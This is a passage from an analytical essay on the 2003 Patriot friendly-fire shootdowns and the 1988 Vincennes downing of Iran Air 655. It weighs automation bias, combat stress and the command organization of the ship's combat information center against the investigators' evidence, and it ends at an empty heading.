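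Evidence against the missile track was available, but perhaps not in time. According to Riggs, an operator could press a tab to see whether a target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but his sources said the Patriots launched before anyone could check. An Army board of inquiry later decided there had been enough evidence to abort the Patriots in flight, a finding that Hawley attributes to hindsight bias.

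Another battery in the battalion, a hundred miles to the south, saw the lead F/A-18 of the same flight change from an unknown contact to a missile symbol. Riggs's sources said its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data and never fired. The comparison is imperfect because this battery was farther to the rear and had more time. If the story is true, a Patriot crew with time to check could reject a false label.

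NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the inquiry found violations of standard launch procedures. This finding would weaken the claim that everyone followed procedure, but Ricks did not mention it in his report on the same summary.

### The F-16

On 24 March, an F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery that he believed was an enemy missile site after its radar locked on to his jet, according to the Defense Science Board (2005). The battery did not launch a missile at the jet, so its crew made no decision to fire that needs explaining. It is unclear whether the pilot's cockpit equipment misidentified the radar or left him to identify it. Automation bias could apply only if the equipment misidentified it.

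He had reason to fear a radar lock from either side, because a Patriot had destroyed the Tornado about a day earlier. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth on other allied pilots whose planes Patriot radars had locked onto. Some dropped chaff, maneuvered hard and radioed control planes to get the lock broken.

StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the Patriot crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic, and that the software apparently recognized the F-16's IFF signal. If so, the system identified the aircraft correctly with no one supervising it. But StrategyPage gives no source, and no other account of the event supports the claim.

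### What the Army's researchers and the Defense Science Board found

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes an Army Research Laboratory assessment that Hawley led. Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, requested it because two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, had been fratricides. Vane was already worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". During the summer and fall of 2004, Hawley's team read inquiry documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and observed training.

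The team traced the shootdowns to what it called undisciplined automation. Designers had automated tasks, and the Army had adopted the result, without due regard for the effect on operators. Operators were left with whatever the system could not handle. During design and testing, developers had paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could reasonably perform them, and how to train for them. They also had not worked out how reliable the system and its crew were together.

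Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. According to Hawley, software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach training or operating procedures. Crews went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. They practiced set routines more than judgment, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), after 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles, Patriot control officers had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

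The test results are the best evidence for Hawley's account, because they came before the shootdowns. There is less evidence for the diagnosis of the operators. Vane wanted to know how the Army had reached the point where such incidents were almost inevitable, so the team did not go through the crews' actions step by step. It inferred automation bias largely from the operators' training and culture, and did not try to show that any particular operator had ignored a reading. Hawley warned against blaming the crews too much, since they had in one sense done what the Army trained them to do.

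A Defense Science Board task force reached a similar view, though only one of the three shortfalls it identified bears directly on automation bias. Patriot's operating method was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust software suited to heavy missile attacks. The task force also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that the military's air-defense systems shared far less information than commanders tended to assume, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone." It recommended more human control over engagements, but cautioned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes.

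### Whether the crews were biased

If a crew has no information except what its system provides, and follows both the system and its drill, it seems wrong to call the crew biased, because its members did not skip any check. The fault then lies with the people who set the classification criteria, sent the battery to war without its communications equipment, or taught the crew that the system did not make such mistakes. Calling this automation bias blames the crew for failures of design, networking and training.

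Some changes after 2003 support this objection. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio for battalion command centers and software that classified airborne objects better. Hawley writes that trainees now learn to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications. If this lesson was new, earlier crews may have had contrary evidence on their consoles without knowing how to look for it.

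A crew could also have had good reason to fire without trusting the system very much. In the previous section, the costs of the two possible mistakes set how sure a captain should be before firing. For a single-seat aircraft the rule becomes

p > 1 / (1 + L),

where p is the probability that the missile is real and L is the number of deaths to expect if it gets through. In Riggs's account the false missile appeared to be heading for the battery itself, in an area where intelligence briefings had predicted chemical attacks. If L is 50, firing costs fewer lives on average whenever p is above about 2%. Even a crew that thought the track was probably false could have had grounds to fire, provided it had no time to check.

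The Tornado carried two people, so the threshold for that launch is 2 / (2 + L). The anti-radiation missile that hit a Patriot radar on 24 March injured nobody, so L may be small. If L is 0.5, the crew should be at least 80% sure before firing, and waiting for more evidence looks more sensible. But this calculation leaves out the troops who would have been exposed to ballistic missiles if the battery had lost its radar. The values of L are illustrative in both cases.

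The 18% figure is also a poor measure of automation bias. It is the proportion of launches that were mistaken, so it leaves out every false track that did not lead to a launch. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200 and only two led to a launch, 99% did not. Many probably required no decision because they vanished quickly or posed no apparent threat. But even if only one in ten required a decision, the crews and their commanders were right 18 times out of 20, much more often than if they had trusted the system absolutely.

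Riggs also reports that the next day, after losing contact with the command center, the battery that had fired saw 15 missile tracks at once. Its officers had authority to fire but did not trust the system enough to do so. They may have known by then what had happened to White's jet.

According to Hawley, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in later operational tests, after the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and had changed its training. They were particularly likely when a test went off-script. If crews who know the system is fallible still accept false tracks, misplaced confidence taught in training cannot be the whole explanation. However, Hawley gives no rates, and crews with too little practice might make the same mistakes without being biased.

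Console records could settle much of the dispute. The case for automation bias would be strong if an operator had time to open the track data but did not, or saw that the target was moving at an aircraft's speed and fired anyway. It would fail if the launch came before anyone could check, or if the track data also resembled a missile's. Such records probably don't exist for the F/A-18, because Riggs's sources said that none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

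It would also help to know whether the battery that shot down the Tornado was in automatic or semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. In automatic mode, the crew's error would have been failing to stop the launch, which is easier to excuse when there is only a minute to decide.

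Researchers could test the general claim in a simulator by giving similar crews the same flight data and one minute to decide, but showing the missile label to only half of them. If the crews who saw the label checked less and fired more, the label would be the cause. If both groups fired equally often, the flight data themselves would be misleading.

On present evidence, the Army as an organization trusted Patriot too much. It is less clear that the crews ignored evidence they could have used. They may have done so with the Tornado, when they could have waited, but the case is weaker for the F/A-18. Kahn and colleagues write that an organization can build automation bias into its training and procedures. This describes the Army's part well, but it does not prove what any operator was thinking.

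### Why the Vincennes does not fit

Automation bias does not explain the Vincennes shootdown, because Aegis had the right data. A crew that accepted the system's output without question would have known that the aircraft was climbing.

Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of bias against automation, the reverse of what happened with Patriot. They show that the two systems offer similar settings, from manual identification to automatic firing. The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track and warned them that the equipment could fail. The comparison shows that relying on human judgment also has risks.

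It explains the events of 3 July less well. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but Aegis did not identify aircraft types. Their evidence for the Navy's skeptical training includes a manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, which may have been written with the Vincennes in mind. There is also little sign that the crew distrusted the altitude readings. The men who reported a descent seem to have believed that they had read it on their consoles.

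The identification supervisor's trust in the Mode II code on his panel comes closest to automation bias. But he attributed the code to Flight 655 himself, and the automatic IFF system had the correct answer, so relying more on the automation would have helped him.

### Whether a label gains authority

A weaker claim may still apply to both systems. Once someone enters a label, others may give it more weight than the evidence justifies, because they see the label but not the reasons for it.

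Central Command's account of the F/A-18 is the best example. Suppose the odds of a real missile are 1 to 20 before any report, and one battery's report multiplies them by 10, raising them to 1 to 2. A second, independent report would raise them to 5 to 1. But if the same interference caused both reports, the second adds nothing, and the odds stay at 1 to 2. The operators treated the reports as corroborating each other, and it is not clear that anyone could have corrected them in the seconds they had.

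On the Vincennes, the aircraft's first label was "unknown, assumed enemy", which was a precaution rather than new evidence. If the aircraft's departure from an Iranian airfield was one reason for the label, an officer who counted both the airfield and the label against the aircraft counted the same fact twice.

The F-14 label was also easier to apply than to remove, and the crew kept it after a second query returned only Mode III. Some doubt remained, since one officer still suggested that the aircraft was commercial and Rogers still held fire at 20 miles. The supervisor had also announced the F-14 aloud, so it is hard to tell how much the crew trusted the label because it came from the computer and how much because they heard a shipmate say it.

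## Combat stress and time pressure

Too much trust in the computer cannot explain why crew members reported that the aircraft was descending while their consoles showed it climbing. The Navy's investigators suggested that combat stress had distorted what the men saw. Stress probably contributed, but the investigators inferred the distortion largely from the error it was supposed to explain, and the altitudes the main witness remembered fit a simpler mistake at least as well.

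### How stress could turn a climb into a descent

Time pressure and stress often occur together, but they are different problems. Time pressure is having too little time to check something. Stress is a person's reaction to danger, noise and overload, and it can cause errors in a check even when there is enough time to make one.

Under stress, people focus on whatever seems most urgent and check everything else less often. They therefore see less evidence that could overturn a belief they formed early, so the belief lasts longer. They may also see, hear or remember a new reading in a way that fits the belief, which is called scenario fulfillment.

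Suppose an operator normally checks a track's altitude six times a minute. If the aircraft is climbing, he sees the figures rise, and a single misread one stands out. If a gunfight leaves him time for only one check a minute, he has almost nothing to compare a misread figure with. If he also believes the aircraft is an F-14 coming in to attack, he expects it to dive, so a wrong figure that suggests a dive will seem right to him.

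### The load in the combat information center

The Vincennes had been firing at Iranian boats for four minutes when Flight 655 took off. According to the US Department of Defense, the crew was fighting at least two groups of boats. The crew was also monitoring the ship's helicopter, which had already come under fire, and an Iranian P-3 patrol aircraft about 60 miles to the west that could have passed targeting information to an attacker. Rogers also had tactical command of the Montgomery and, from about 0651, the Sides.

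At 0650 a round jammed in the forward gun. To keep the after gun pointed at the boats, the tactical action officer put the rudder over 30 degrees at 30 knots. The ship heeled sharply, books and loose equipment fell from desks and consoles, and the lights in the large screens flickered. Fogarty added that the memory of the attack on the Stark would also have weighed on the men.

Rogers kept his own display and cursor on the boats, which he considered the more immediate threat. He had about 220 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. If, for illustration, he gave four-fifths of that time to the boats, he would have had 44 seconds left for the aircraft. That would have been enough to glance at a readout several times, but not to sort out conflicting reports from his crew.

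Rogers could not gain much more time by waiting. At 380 knots, the aircraft covered a mile every nine and a half seconds. Crowe wrote that Rogers had to act before it came much closer than ten miles, because his own missiles needed room to work and Iranian aircraft could carry missiles with a range of up to 13 miles. That gave him about a minute and a half from the 20-mile point, where he first held fire.

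Time pressure explains fairly well why Rogers relied on what others told him. It is a weaker excuse for his air-warfare adviser, who could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him. The adviser testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and that the data had meant nothing to him.

### The medical team's reasoning

Fogarty asked for medical help because the testimony did not match the tapes. The Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the formal hearing had closed on 19 July. Fogarty signed his report on 28 July, so they had nine days at most. He asked them whether the situation had affected the crew's ability to perceive and pass on the data available to them. His question was based on the assumption that the crew had the correct data.

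Fogarty's opinions on the crew's psychology drew heavily on the team's conclusions. Stress, unconscious distortion of data and "task fixation" (staying on one task when another needs attention) "may have played a major role." After hearing of the Mode II reply, the tactical information coordinator and the identification supervisor became convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. From then on, in Fogarty's view, the tactical information coordinator unconsciously made the evidence fit an attack. This coordinator also took on a leading role because he thought the ship's air-warfare coordinator was weak and inexperienced, and the others accepted his reports.

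General Crist was more confident. He called scenario fulfillment the most reasonable explanation of the altitude reports, and blamed a combination of fatigue, combat, stress and tension. He reasoned that the coordinator could not have been reporting what his console displayed, because it would have shown the aircraft climbing. The coordinator had no doubt that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings, and someone in that state may reject figures that do not fit.

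Crist also cited witnesses who reported that the coordinator was yelling toward the end, a sign of stress that doesn't depend on the altitude error. The coordinator testified that he had used every gap on the circuit to keep the senior officers informed, in case the gunfight distracted them. Crist took this as a sign of mental agitation too, but a calm man with a distracted captain might have done the same.

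The tapes contain another sign that the crew was struggling. In the last minute or so before Rogers turned the firing key, the system kept prompting the air-warfare coordinator to select a weapon, and he pressed the wrong button five times. He pressed the right one three seconds after Rogers turned the key. Stress could explain this, but so could inexperience.

### What the remembered altitudes suggest

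Crist's argument by elimination has a gap. The coordinator's console displayed the aircraft's range as well as its altitude, and Fogarty had suggested that the coordinator confused the two. The coordinator's testimony supports that explanation more strongly than either officer noted.

He recalled that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet when it was 15 miles away, stayed at that altitude until 11 miles, and then descended. Crist put the reported rate of descent at 1,000 feet per mile. The last column below shows what someone would report if he read the range in miles as the altitude in thousands of feet.

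| Range (nautical miles) | Altitude the coordinator recalled (feet) | Altitude in the ship's system (feet) | Range misread as altitude (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11,000 | about 11,000 | 15,000 |
| 11 | 11,000 | between 12,370 and 12,950 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 12,950 | 10,000 |

At 15 miles the coordinator had the correct altitude. From 11 miles in, every altitude he recalled, in thousands of feet, equals the range in miles. This would fit his misreading range as altitude, which would make the aircraft appear to descend exactly 1,000 feet per mile. If he had merely expected an attack, he could have imagined a dive at any rate. The match is not conclusive, because he gave these figures from memory and may have rounded them.

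The coordinator probably remembered the ranges wrongly. According to the tapes, the aircraft reached 11 miles a few seconds after Rogers had turned the key, so a first report of a descent at that range would have come too late to influence him. But Rogers and his adviser both said that they had heard of a descent before the decision, and the investigators concluded that the first report came 20 to 30 seconds before it.

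A person can make this kind of slip without any belief about F-14s. Noise and hurry make it more likely, and Fogarty attributed it to the excitement of the coming engagement. Expectation may still explain why the coordinator did not question a sudden fall after several minutes of steady climbing, and why the adviser passed it on.

A different report better supports scenario fulfillment. In the last minute and 40 seconds, the adviser told Rogers that the aircraft had veered from its route into an attack profile. The ship's system recorded a nearly constant course of 210 or 211 degrees. Confusing range with altitude cannot explain a false report of a turn, and the altitude and course errors both made the aircraft look more like an attacker. But the aircraft's bearing from the cruiser did change, from 25 degrees at first detection to 10 degrees at launch, so the adviser may have misinterpreted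 a real movement on his display.

The crew also correctly reported that the aircraft was speeding up. It accelerated from about 300 knots at 0649 to 385 knots at launch. Crist listed the increasing speed alongside the false report of a descent, but the crew did not have to distort the data to see the acceleration.

### Five operators at five consoles

Rogers rejected the diagnosis of stress. In his memoir *Storm Center*, which Roberts quotes, he describes putting his question about the five consoles to a Navy medical team. The team replied that expectation can lead people to misinterpret data, and that combat stress can make this more likely. But the team thought it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people would all make the same mistake.

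Roberts treats these doctors as the team that advised Fogarty, and contrasts their answer to Rogers with the diagnosis in the report. There were probably two teams. The one Rogers describes spent three days with the crew and left the ship on 7 August, when Fogarty's report was ten days old and already contained a medical statement. If so, two groups of Navy doctors disagreed, and the only source here for what one of them concluded is Rogers, the captain whose crew it was judging.

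The second team also found no mental illness and declared the crew fit for operations. This is weak evidence about how the crew performed on 3 July, because a healthy person can misread a number during a gunfight and be well a month later.

The objection about five operators is stronger, but it assumes that the five made their mistakes independently. Suppose each had a one in ten chance of misreading the altitude. The chance that all five would do so independently is

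0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose the coordinator misread it and announced a descent, and that each of the other four had an even chance of believing him:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00625, or 1 in 160.

The figures are invented, but they show how much the strength of the testimony depends on the witnesses being independent, which Crowe could not establish. The men shared voice circuits, so one man speaking loudly could have led several others to sincerely report the same thing.

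One operator's testimony about the timing counts against this version. He said that the aircraft started to descend when it was between 25 and 20 miles away, well before the coordinator's reports, and that he had reported this on another circuit. A second man also remembered the altitude falling at about that point. However, a crew member who was broadcasting warnings did not recall hearing any such report on that circuit. If the early reports were actually made, the coordinator was not the only source of the error, and the doctors' objection becomes somewhat more convincing again.

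### From a possibility to a finding

Five psychologists testified on behalf of the American Psychological Association before a panel of the House Armed Services Committee on 6 October 1988. They said that predictable failings of human judgment under intense stress, compounded by complex technology, had "clearly contributed" to the shootdown. According to Roberts, they based this on Fogarty's report and the reviews by his superiors. Fogarty had written only that stress "may" have played a major role.

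Squires (1988) reports in *Peril for Pilots* that Richard Pew said people make more mistakes when they have to switch to a new task before finishing the last one, because switching puts heavy demands on memory. Richard Nisbett said that people under stress may treat other people's judgments as fact. Nisbett's point closely matches the adviser's account of why he didn't check the altitude.

Robert Helmreich was struck by how many military personnel believed that stress did not affect them. He thought that with more training in stressful situations the Vincennes crew "might have stopped and examined the links in the chain." By this he meant double-checking what was happening, not rereading a manual. His description of the scene may have overstated the danger. As Squires reports it, the ship heeled 30 degrees and men dodged flying debris, but the investigators gave 30 degrees as the rudder angle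 and described equipment falling from desks and consoles.

The psychologists had good grounds for saying that people under such a load often make mistakes of this kind. They could not determine from the investigation whether stress had caused this particular mistake, because Fogarty's team never managed to reconcile the altitude reports with the tapes. Nisbett was right that errors of this type could be anticipated, but nobody could have predicted that an operator would report a descent at that moment.

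Roberts argues that speculation had come to be treated as fact. The psychologists asked for more research on decisions in combat, and Congress funded a program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Researchers in the program then cited the Vincennes as an example of how stress can affect decisions. No one added new evidence about the crew along the way. Readers of the later research may take the example as confirmation of the original diagnosis, when it only repeats it.

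### Whether stress explains too much

Stress could explain almost any mistake the crew might have made. If the aircraft had been an F-14 and Rogers had ignored it, investigators could have said that stress fixed his attention on the boats. The explanation is informative only if it predicts which errors will occur and when.

The stress explanation fits the timing of the errors poorly. The guns had been firing since 0643, and the jam and the hard turn came at about 0650. Yet the crew's warnings gave correct altitudes through 0652, and the coordinator was right at 15 miles. If the noise and motion had caused the misreading, one would expect errors earlier. Tension may have kept rising as the aircraft came closer, or fatigue may have built up, but both are after-the-fact additions to the theory.

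Stress also does not explain why some men misread the altitude while others in the same room did not. The defense of the theory is that stress can be necessary for an error without being sufficient. Suppose a calm operator misreads an altitude once in 1,000 looks, and an operator in a gunfight once in 50. Most of the crew would still read it correctly during the gunfight, but 19 out of 20 of the mistakes made there would not have happened in calm conditions.

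The reply is sound, but it depends on knowing the two error rates. Researchers could measure them in a simulator by showing matched crews the same climbing aircraft, with and without a gunfight, and telling half of each group that it was an F-14. If stress only makes people careless, some of the altitudes they report should be too high and others too low. If scenario fulfillment is the cause, the crews who heard "F-14" should err mainly by reporting a descent.

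Evidence from the other ships neither confirms nor rules out the stress explanation. The crew of the Sides, which was not in the gunfight, read the altitude correctly, as the stress explanation predicts. But an observer on board described growing excitement and yelling in the ship's CIC about a commercial aircraft, and he still read an altitude of about 11,000 feet, so excitement alone was not enough to distort the reading, at least for him. The Montgomery was in the same gunfight as the Vincennes and would have been a better comparison, but her radar never picked up the airliner.

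It is also hard to say what would have happened without the stress. The gunfight added to the stress, but it was also evidence of a threat, because Rogers suspected that the aircraft was connected with the boats. Without the gunfight, the crew would have been calmer and Rogers would have had less reason to fear an attack. If he had then held fire, nobody could say which change was responsible.

People were concerned about the effects of stress before the shootdown. Fogarty attached to his report a magazine article titled "Testing Human Stress in C3I" (command, control, communications and intelligence), published in March 1987, 16 months before the shootdown. Crist later recommended that the Navy consider measuring human performance in its battle simulations to learn how overload and stress affected participants. The article shows that the general risk was foreseeable, but not that anyone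 had predicted this error.

Dotterway, who proposed that the crew had been looking at a different aircraft, concluded that stress mattered less than the investigators had thought. She put more weight on the fact that little was in place to correct a mistake once it had begun. Roberts describes Dotterway's diagram of the events as a set of loops, nearly all of which amplified an error and only one of which counteracted it. Her point about correction holds even if the theory about the second aircraft is wrong. Stress may have made the first mistake more likely, but the mistake reached Rogers because nobody checked the report against a console.

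### The Patriot crews

Scenario fulfillment explains little about the Patriot shootdowns. Crew members on the Vincennes reported a descent that their system did not show. In 2003, the Patriot system itself displayed the aircraft as missiles, so operators could misidentify them even if they read their screens correctly.

Stress might have made a crew less likely to query the track or wait for its flight path to change. But neither the RAF Board's eight contributory factors nor the Defense Science Board's three shortfalls included stress. Fear also did not always lead to firing, since by Riggs's account the battery that had shot down the F/A-18 held fire when more missile tracks appeared the next day.

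Time pressure has more support, since the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and the crews that faced the F/A-18 may have had only seconds. The battery farther south that held fire had more time but was also in less danger, so either difference could explain its decision.

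## Command culture and crew organization

Stress may have made a misreading more likely, but it does not explain why the Vincennes was in a gunfight under an airway, or why nobody stopped a wrong report before it reached Rogers. Critics blame the gunfight on an aggressive captain, and they have a reasonable case, although much of their evidence dates from after the shootdown. The failure to stop the report has more to do with how Rogers had arranged the watch in the CIC, and the evidence for that is better.

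### The "robo-cruiser"

The best-known critic is Carlson, the captain of the Sides. In September 1989 he wrote in the naval magazine *Proceedings* that the Vincennes had been nicknamed "Robo Cruiser" for its aggressive behavior. He had watched the ship for a month before the shootdown, and his impression was that "an atmosphere of restraint was not her long suit," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*.

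Cox attributes the nickname partly to the power of Aegis and partly to how Rogers handled his ship. He writes that Rogers repeatedly lobbied Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the commander of Joint Task Force Middle East, for a more active role than air defense over the southern Gulf. A camera team on board filmed the crew, and Cox describes cheering, shouting and an atmosphere like that of a football game. He says some other captains thought Rogers had got himself into trouble by being too aggressive.

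Carlson watched the Vincennes operate, but he also had a stake in the argument. He had judged the aircraft harmless but had not told the cruiser's crew, and his silence mattered less if they would have fired anyway. He may still be right about the ship, but his account needs other evidence to support it.

### The pursuit of the gunboats

The more serious charge is that Rogers chose the fight. Fogarty's investigation and Cox's history describe the hours before it differently.

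| Point | US Department of Defense | Cox |
|---|---|---|
| Move north | The destroyer squadron commander ordered it at 0412Z | Rogers left his station as a precaution, and the squadron commander countermanded the move |
| Shots at the helicopter | The crew saw flashes and smoke about 100 yards away | One boat fired ten rounds ahead of the helicopter, probably as a warning |
| Entry into Iranian waters | During the engagement | While closing on the boats, before opening fire |
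| Shells fired by the cruiser | 72 | Almost 100 |

The first two rows may be compatible. Two hours passed between the order to go north and the shots at the helicopter, so Rogers could have gone north under orders and then gone farther than his superior wanted. Cox lists only Fogarty's report and a 2012 book by the historian David Crist as his sources, so any details in his account that are not in the report presumably come from the book.

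Cox writes that Less did not know the Vincennes was in Iranian waters when he gave permission to fire. Newsweek's 1992 article *Sea of Lies*, by John Barry and Roger Charles, also reported that the cruiser was there and accused officials of concealing it.

Fogarty's own figures allow a rough check. Iran claims a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles. The airliner came down 6.5 miles east of Hengam, an Iranian island, and the first missile hit it eight miles almost due north of the cruiser. If the wreck fell directly below that point, the cruiser's distance from the island was

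√(6.5² + 8²) ≈ 10 nautical miles.

The aircraft was flying toward the ship, so the wreckage probably fell closer to it, which would put the ship even nearer the island. The position Fogarty gives for 0610Z is about 14 miles from Hengam, so the Vincennes crossed the line at some point in the next 44 minutes. At 30 knots it could have done so in a few minutes, well before its guns opened fire at 0643, but these figures don't show whether it did.

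### Rogers's answer

Rogers testified that he had been prepared to break off and changed his mind only when the boats began to close on his ships. He had identified them as the group that fired on the helicopter. They were faster and more maneuverable than the cruiser, and their usual tactic was to attack together at high speed, raking a ship's superstructure with gunfire and rockets. Before permission came, Less asked him to verify that the boats were not leaving, and the Vincennes crew answered that they were closing.

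That answer is less informative than it sounds, because the Vincennes was also heading toward the boats. A cruiser moving at 30 knots toward a stationary boat closes the range by half a nautical mile a minute. The captain of the Montgomery reported that two boats appeared to approach, but also that they were maneuvering erratically, which an observer could have seen as an attack or as confusion.

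Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently in firing on the aircraft and had applied the rules of engagement correctly in both fights, and that no one in the Navy had been negligent or culpable. Crowe went further, writing that Rogers had "no other prudent or responsible course" given what was in his mind. He held that the Iranians had started the surface action and were mainly responsible for the deaths.

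The best evidence that Rogers did not simply want to shoot is that he had permission to fire at 20 miles but let the aircraft come much closer. Fogarty took this delay as a sign that Rogers understood how serious the decision was.

The finding that Rogers was prudent in firing the missiles does not settle whether he needed to fight the boats in the first place. The case against him depends more on whether the boats were still a threat when he pursued them. Cox writes that they were not attacking merchant ships, and Fogarty records that no merchant ship had asked for help that morning. But someone had fired near a US helicopter, and ignoring that would also have been risky.

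### What was on record before the shootdown

Carlson published his criticism 14 months after the event, and Cox wrote 30 years after it. Cox cites no document from before 3 July for either the nickname or the lobbying. An officer who knows that a ship's crew killed 290 civilians may remember the ship's earlier behavior as more reckless than it seemed at the time.

Records from before 3 July give mixed evidence of how aggressive the Vincennes was. The Navy had given the ship its highest readiness ratings in April, but those measure training and equipment, not restraint. By the task force's count, its ships issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft between 2 June and 2 July, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The USS Spruance, which patrolled the eastern entrance to the strait, issued the most. The count does not show that the Vincennes was unusually aggressive,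 but the number of challenges a ship issues depends heavily on where it patrols.

Other American ships besides the Vincennes also confronted the Iranians. On 2 July the Montgomery fired a warning shot at gunboats attacking a Danish merchant ship, and the cruiser USS Halsey warned off an Iranian F-14. The Montgomery also opened fire alongside the Vincennes on 3 July, although by then Rogers had tactical control of both ships.

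Two messages among Fogarty's exhibits could be much better evidence of how Rogers handled his ship than memories of a nickname, because they were written before anyone had to explain the shootdown. Both date from 2 June, during the month when Carlson was watching the Vincennes. One is the Montgomery's message about that day's operations, and the other, from the Vincennes, has the subject "SAAM board/seizure." Fogarty's published findings do not describe what happened that day.

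### The changed watch in the CIC

The organizational explanation does not require a reckless captain. It concerns who was supposed to check the air picture.

Less had put the Vincennes in charge of air defense for the whole task force. On the way to the Gulf, Rogers and his senior officers reorganized the watch for that role. Normally, the ship's air-warfare coordinator compiled the air picture and reported threats. Under the new arrangement, a more senior officer sat at Rogers's left as his air-warfare adviser and took over most of that work. Rogers chose the officer he considered best at air warfare, who had served on the ship for five years and was fully qualified as a coordinator.

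This put Rogers's best officer next to him but weakened the position below. General Crist wrote that the new coordinator was inexperienced and had qualified only through on-the-job training. According to Fogarty, he was left "acting largely as a console operator." The adviser had to follow air defense for both the force and the ship while reporting the air and surface situations to Less by radio. Fogarty thought this workload reduced the adviser's ability to assess the aircraft independently.

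Rogers used "command by negation," under which subordinates act on their own judgment unless the commander overrules them. He did not usually read his own console, because he thought the operators were better trained to do it. He therefore relied on spoken summaries from his adviser, who relied on spoken reports from the operators. Admiral Less, who had no working data link to show him the aircraft, relied in turn on Rogers.

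These reports went over a voice circuit that the Navy had reserved for the captain and a few coordinators, but other stations had joined in. The extra load degraded the circuit, so the crew had to switch back and forth between it and a second one. Crew members had difficulty passing on information and did not always follow the standard procedure for calling one another.

The inexperienced coordinator directly affected at least one check. Rogers had ordered the fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft, but the coordinator did not complete the authorization, which a more experienced officer might have done in seconds.

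Crist also thought that the new arrangement had removed a double check on the altitude reports. A simple calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose that under the old arrangement the coordinator and a less busy adviser would each have checked a surprising report half the time. A false report would have passed both with a probability of

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Suppose that after the change the coordinator checked one such report in ten and the overloaded adviser one in five. The probability becomes

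0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two men checked independently. With these numbers, misreadings would have been no more likely under the new watch, but each one would have been nearly three times as likely to reach the captain.

Crist did not blame Rogers for this. He called the change a sound tactical decision and wrote that earlier drills gave Rogers no reason to foresee the result. The drills did give no warning, but they tested a different problem. On 9 May, near the Philippines, the crew practiced against 17 attacking aircraft amid other air traffic and told friend from enemy mainly by encrypted Mode 4 IFF. In the Gulf they had to tell Iranian fighters from airliners, neither of which would reply in Mode 4. The ship had also left for the Gulf at short notice and missed two exercises designed for ships going there.

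Fogarty found the ship's battle doctrine sound, but his recommendations suggest a harsher view of the watch. He wanted Rogers to strengthen the coordinator's position and, if the Vincennes kept dividing its watch this way, to stop using the adviser as a radio talker. He also suggested that the Navy fly some target drones on airliner routes during live missile exercises. Crowe added that the adviser or the coordinator should confirm important reports, especially those that arrive just before the captain fires.

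### Dotterway's analysis

Dotterway, the Air Force captain who proposed the theory of the second aircraft, also tried to study the crew's organization systematically. She took data from the unclassified version of Fogarty's report and transcripts of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, and interviewed Rogers. She plotted the altitudes, ranges, speeds and times that the crew remembered against those in the ship's system data, and compared the two sets using correlation and regression. She then refined the set of recollections and repeated the comparison.

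Dotterway then used three models to look for causes: one to trace how one event led to the next, one to examine how factors such as the crew's tasks, structure, technology and culture depended on one another, and one to look for feedback loops.

She concluded that the figures supported Rogers's argument about the track number, and that the crew's most important error was its failure to tell two aircraft apart. She attributed that failure mainly to a lack of negative feedback, meaning correction that brings a system back when it drifts, as a thermostat does. A man in the CIC who compared the spoken altitude with the one on his console would have supplied that correction.

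The statistics don't explain why the operators and the system disagreed. One operator remembered the aircraft at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away and at 7,800 feet at 10 miles, a descent of 280 feet per mile. The system showed it climbing from 8,400 to 12,950 feet over the same distance, or about 303 feet per mile. The same discrepancy would appear whether the operator saw another aircraft, misread his console or misremembered the figures afterward.

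The recollections are also poorly suited to regression, because the men may have picked up errors from one another. If five men repeat one mistake, a line fitted to their answers looks better supported than it is. Dotterway wrote that she was trying to show how to study such problems, not to find out the truth.

### From the gunfight to the altitude error

If Rogers had stayed on his assigned station, which Cox places about 50 miles away, he would almost certainly not have fired on Flight 655. The shootdown also depended on the airliner's late departure, because if it had left on time at 0620Z, it would have passed the ships before they opened fire. Neither fact explains why the crew mistook an airliner for a fighter.

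An aggressive culture could have contributed to that mistake by making the crew expect attacks. But the expectation had other sources, including intelligence warnings sent to every US ship in the area. One officer felt free to suggest that the aircraft was commercial, and Rogers acknowledged him. If Rogers had taught his crew to report only threats, he probably would not have received that warning, though nobody on the Vincennes seems to have followed it up.

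The Sides is a useful comparison because it had no such reputation and was not in the gunfight. According to a 1993 U.S. Naval Institute case study, its captain, Carlson, learned only after the shootdown that his own specialists had correctly identified the aircraft's civilian transponder. He still judged the aircraft correctly, partly because it would pass well clear of his ship. The problem of getting doubts and corrections to a captain was therefore not unique to Rogers's command.

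### The Patriot branch

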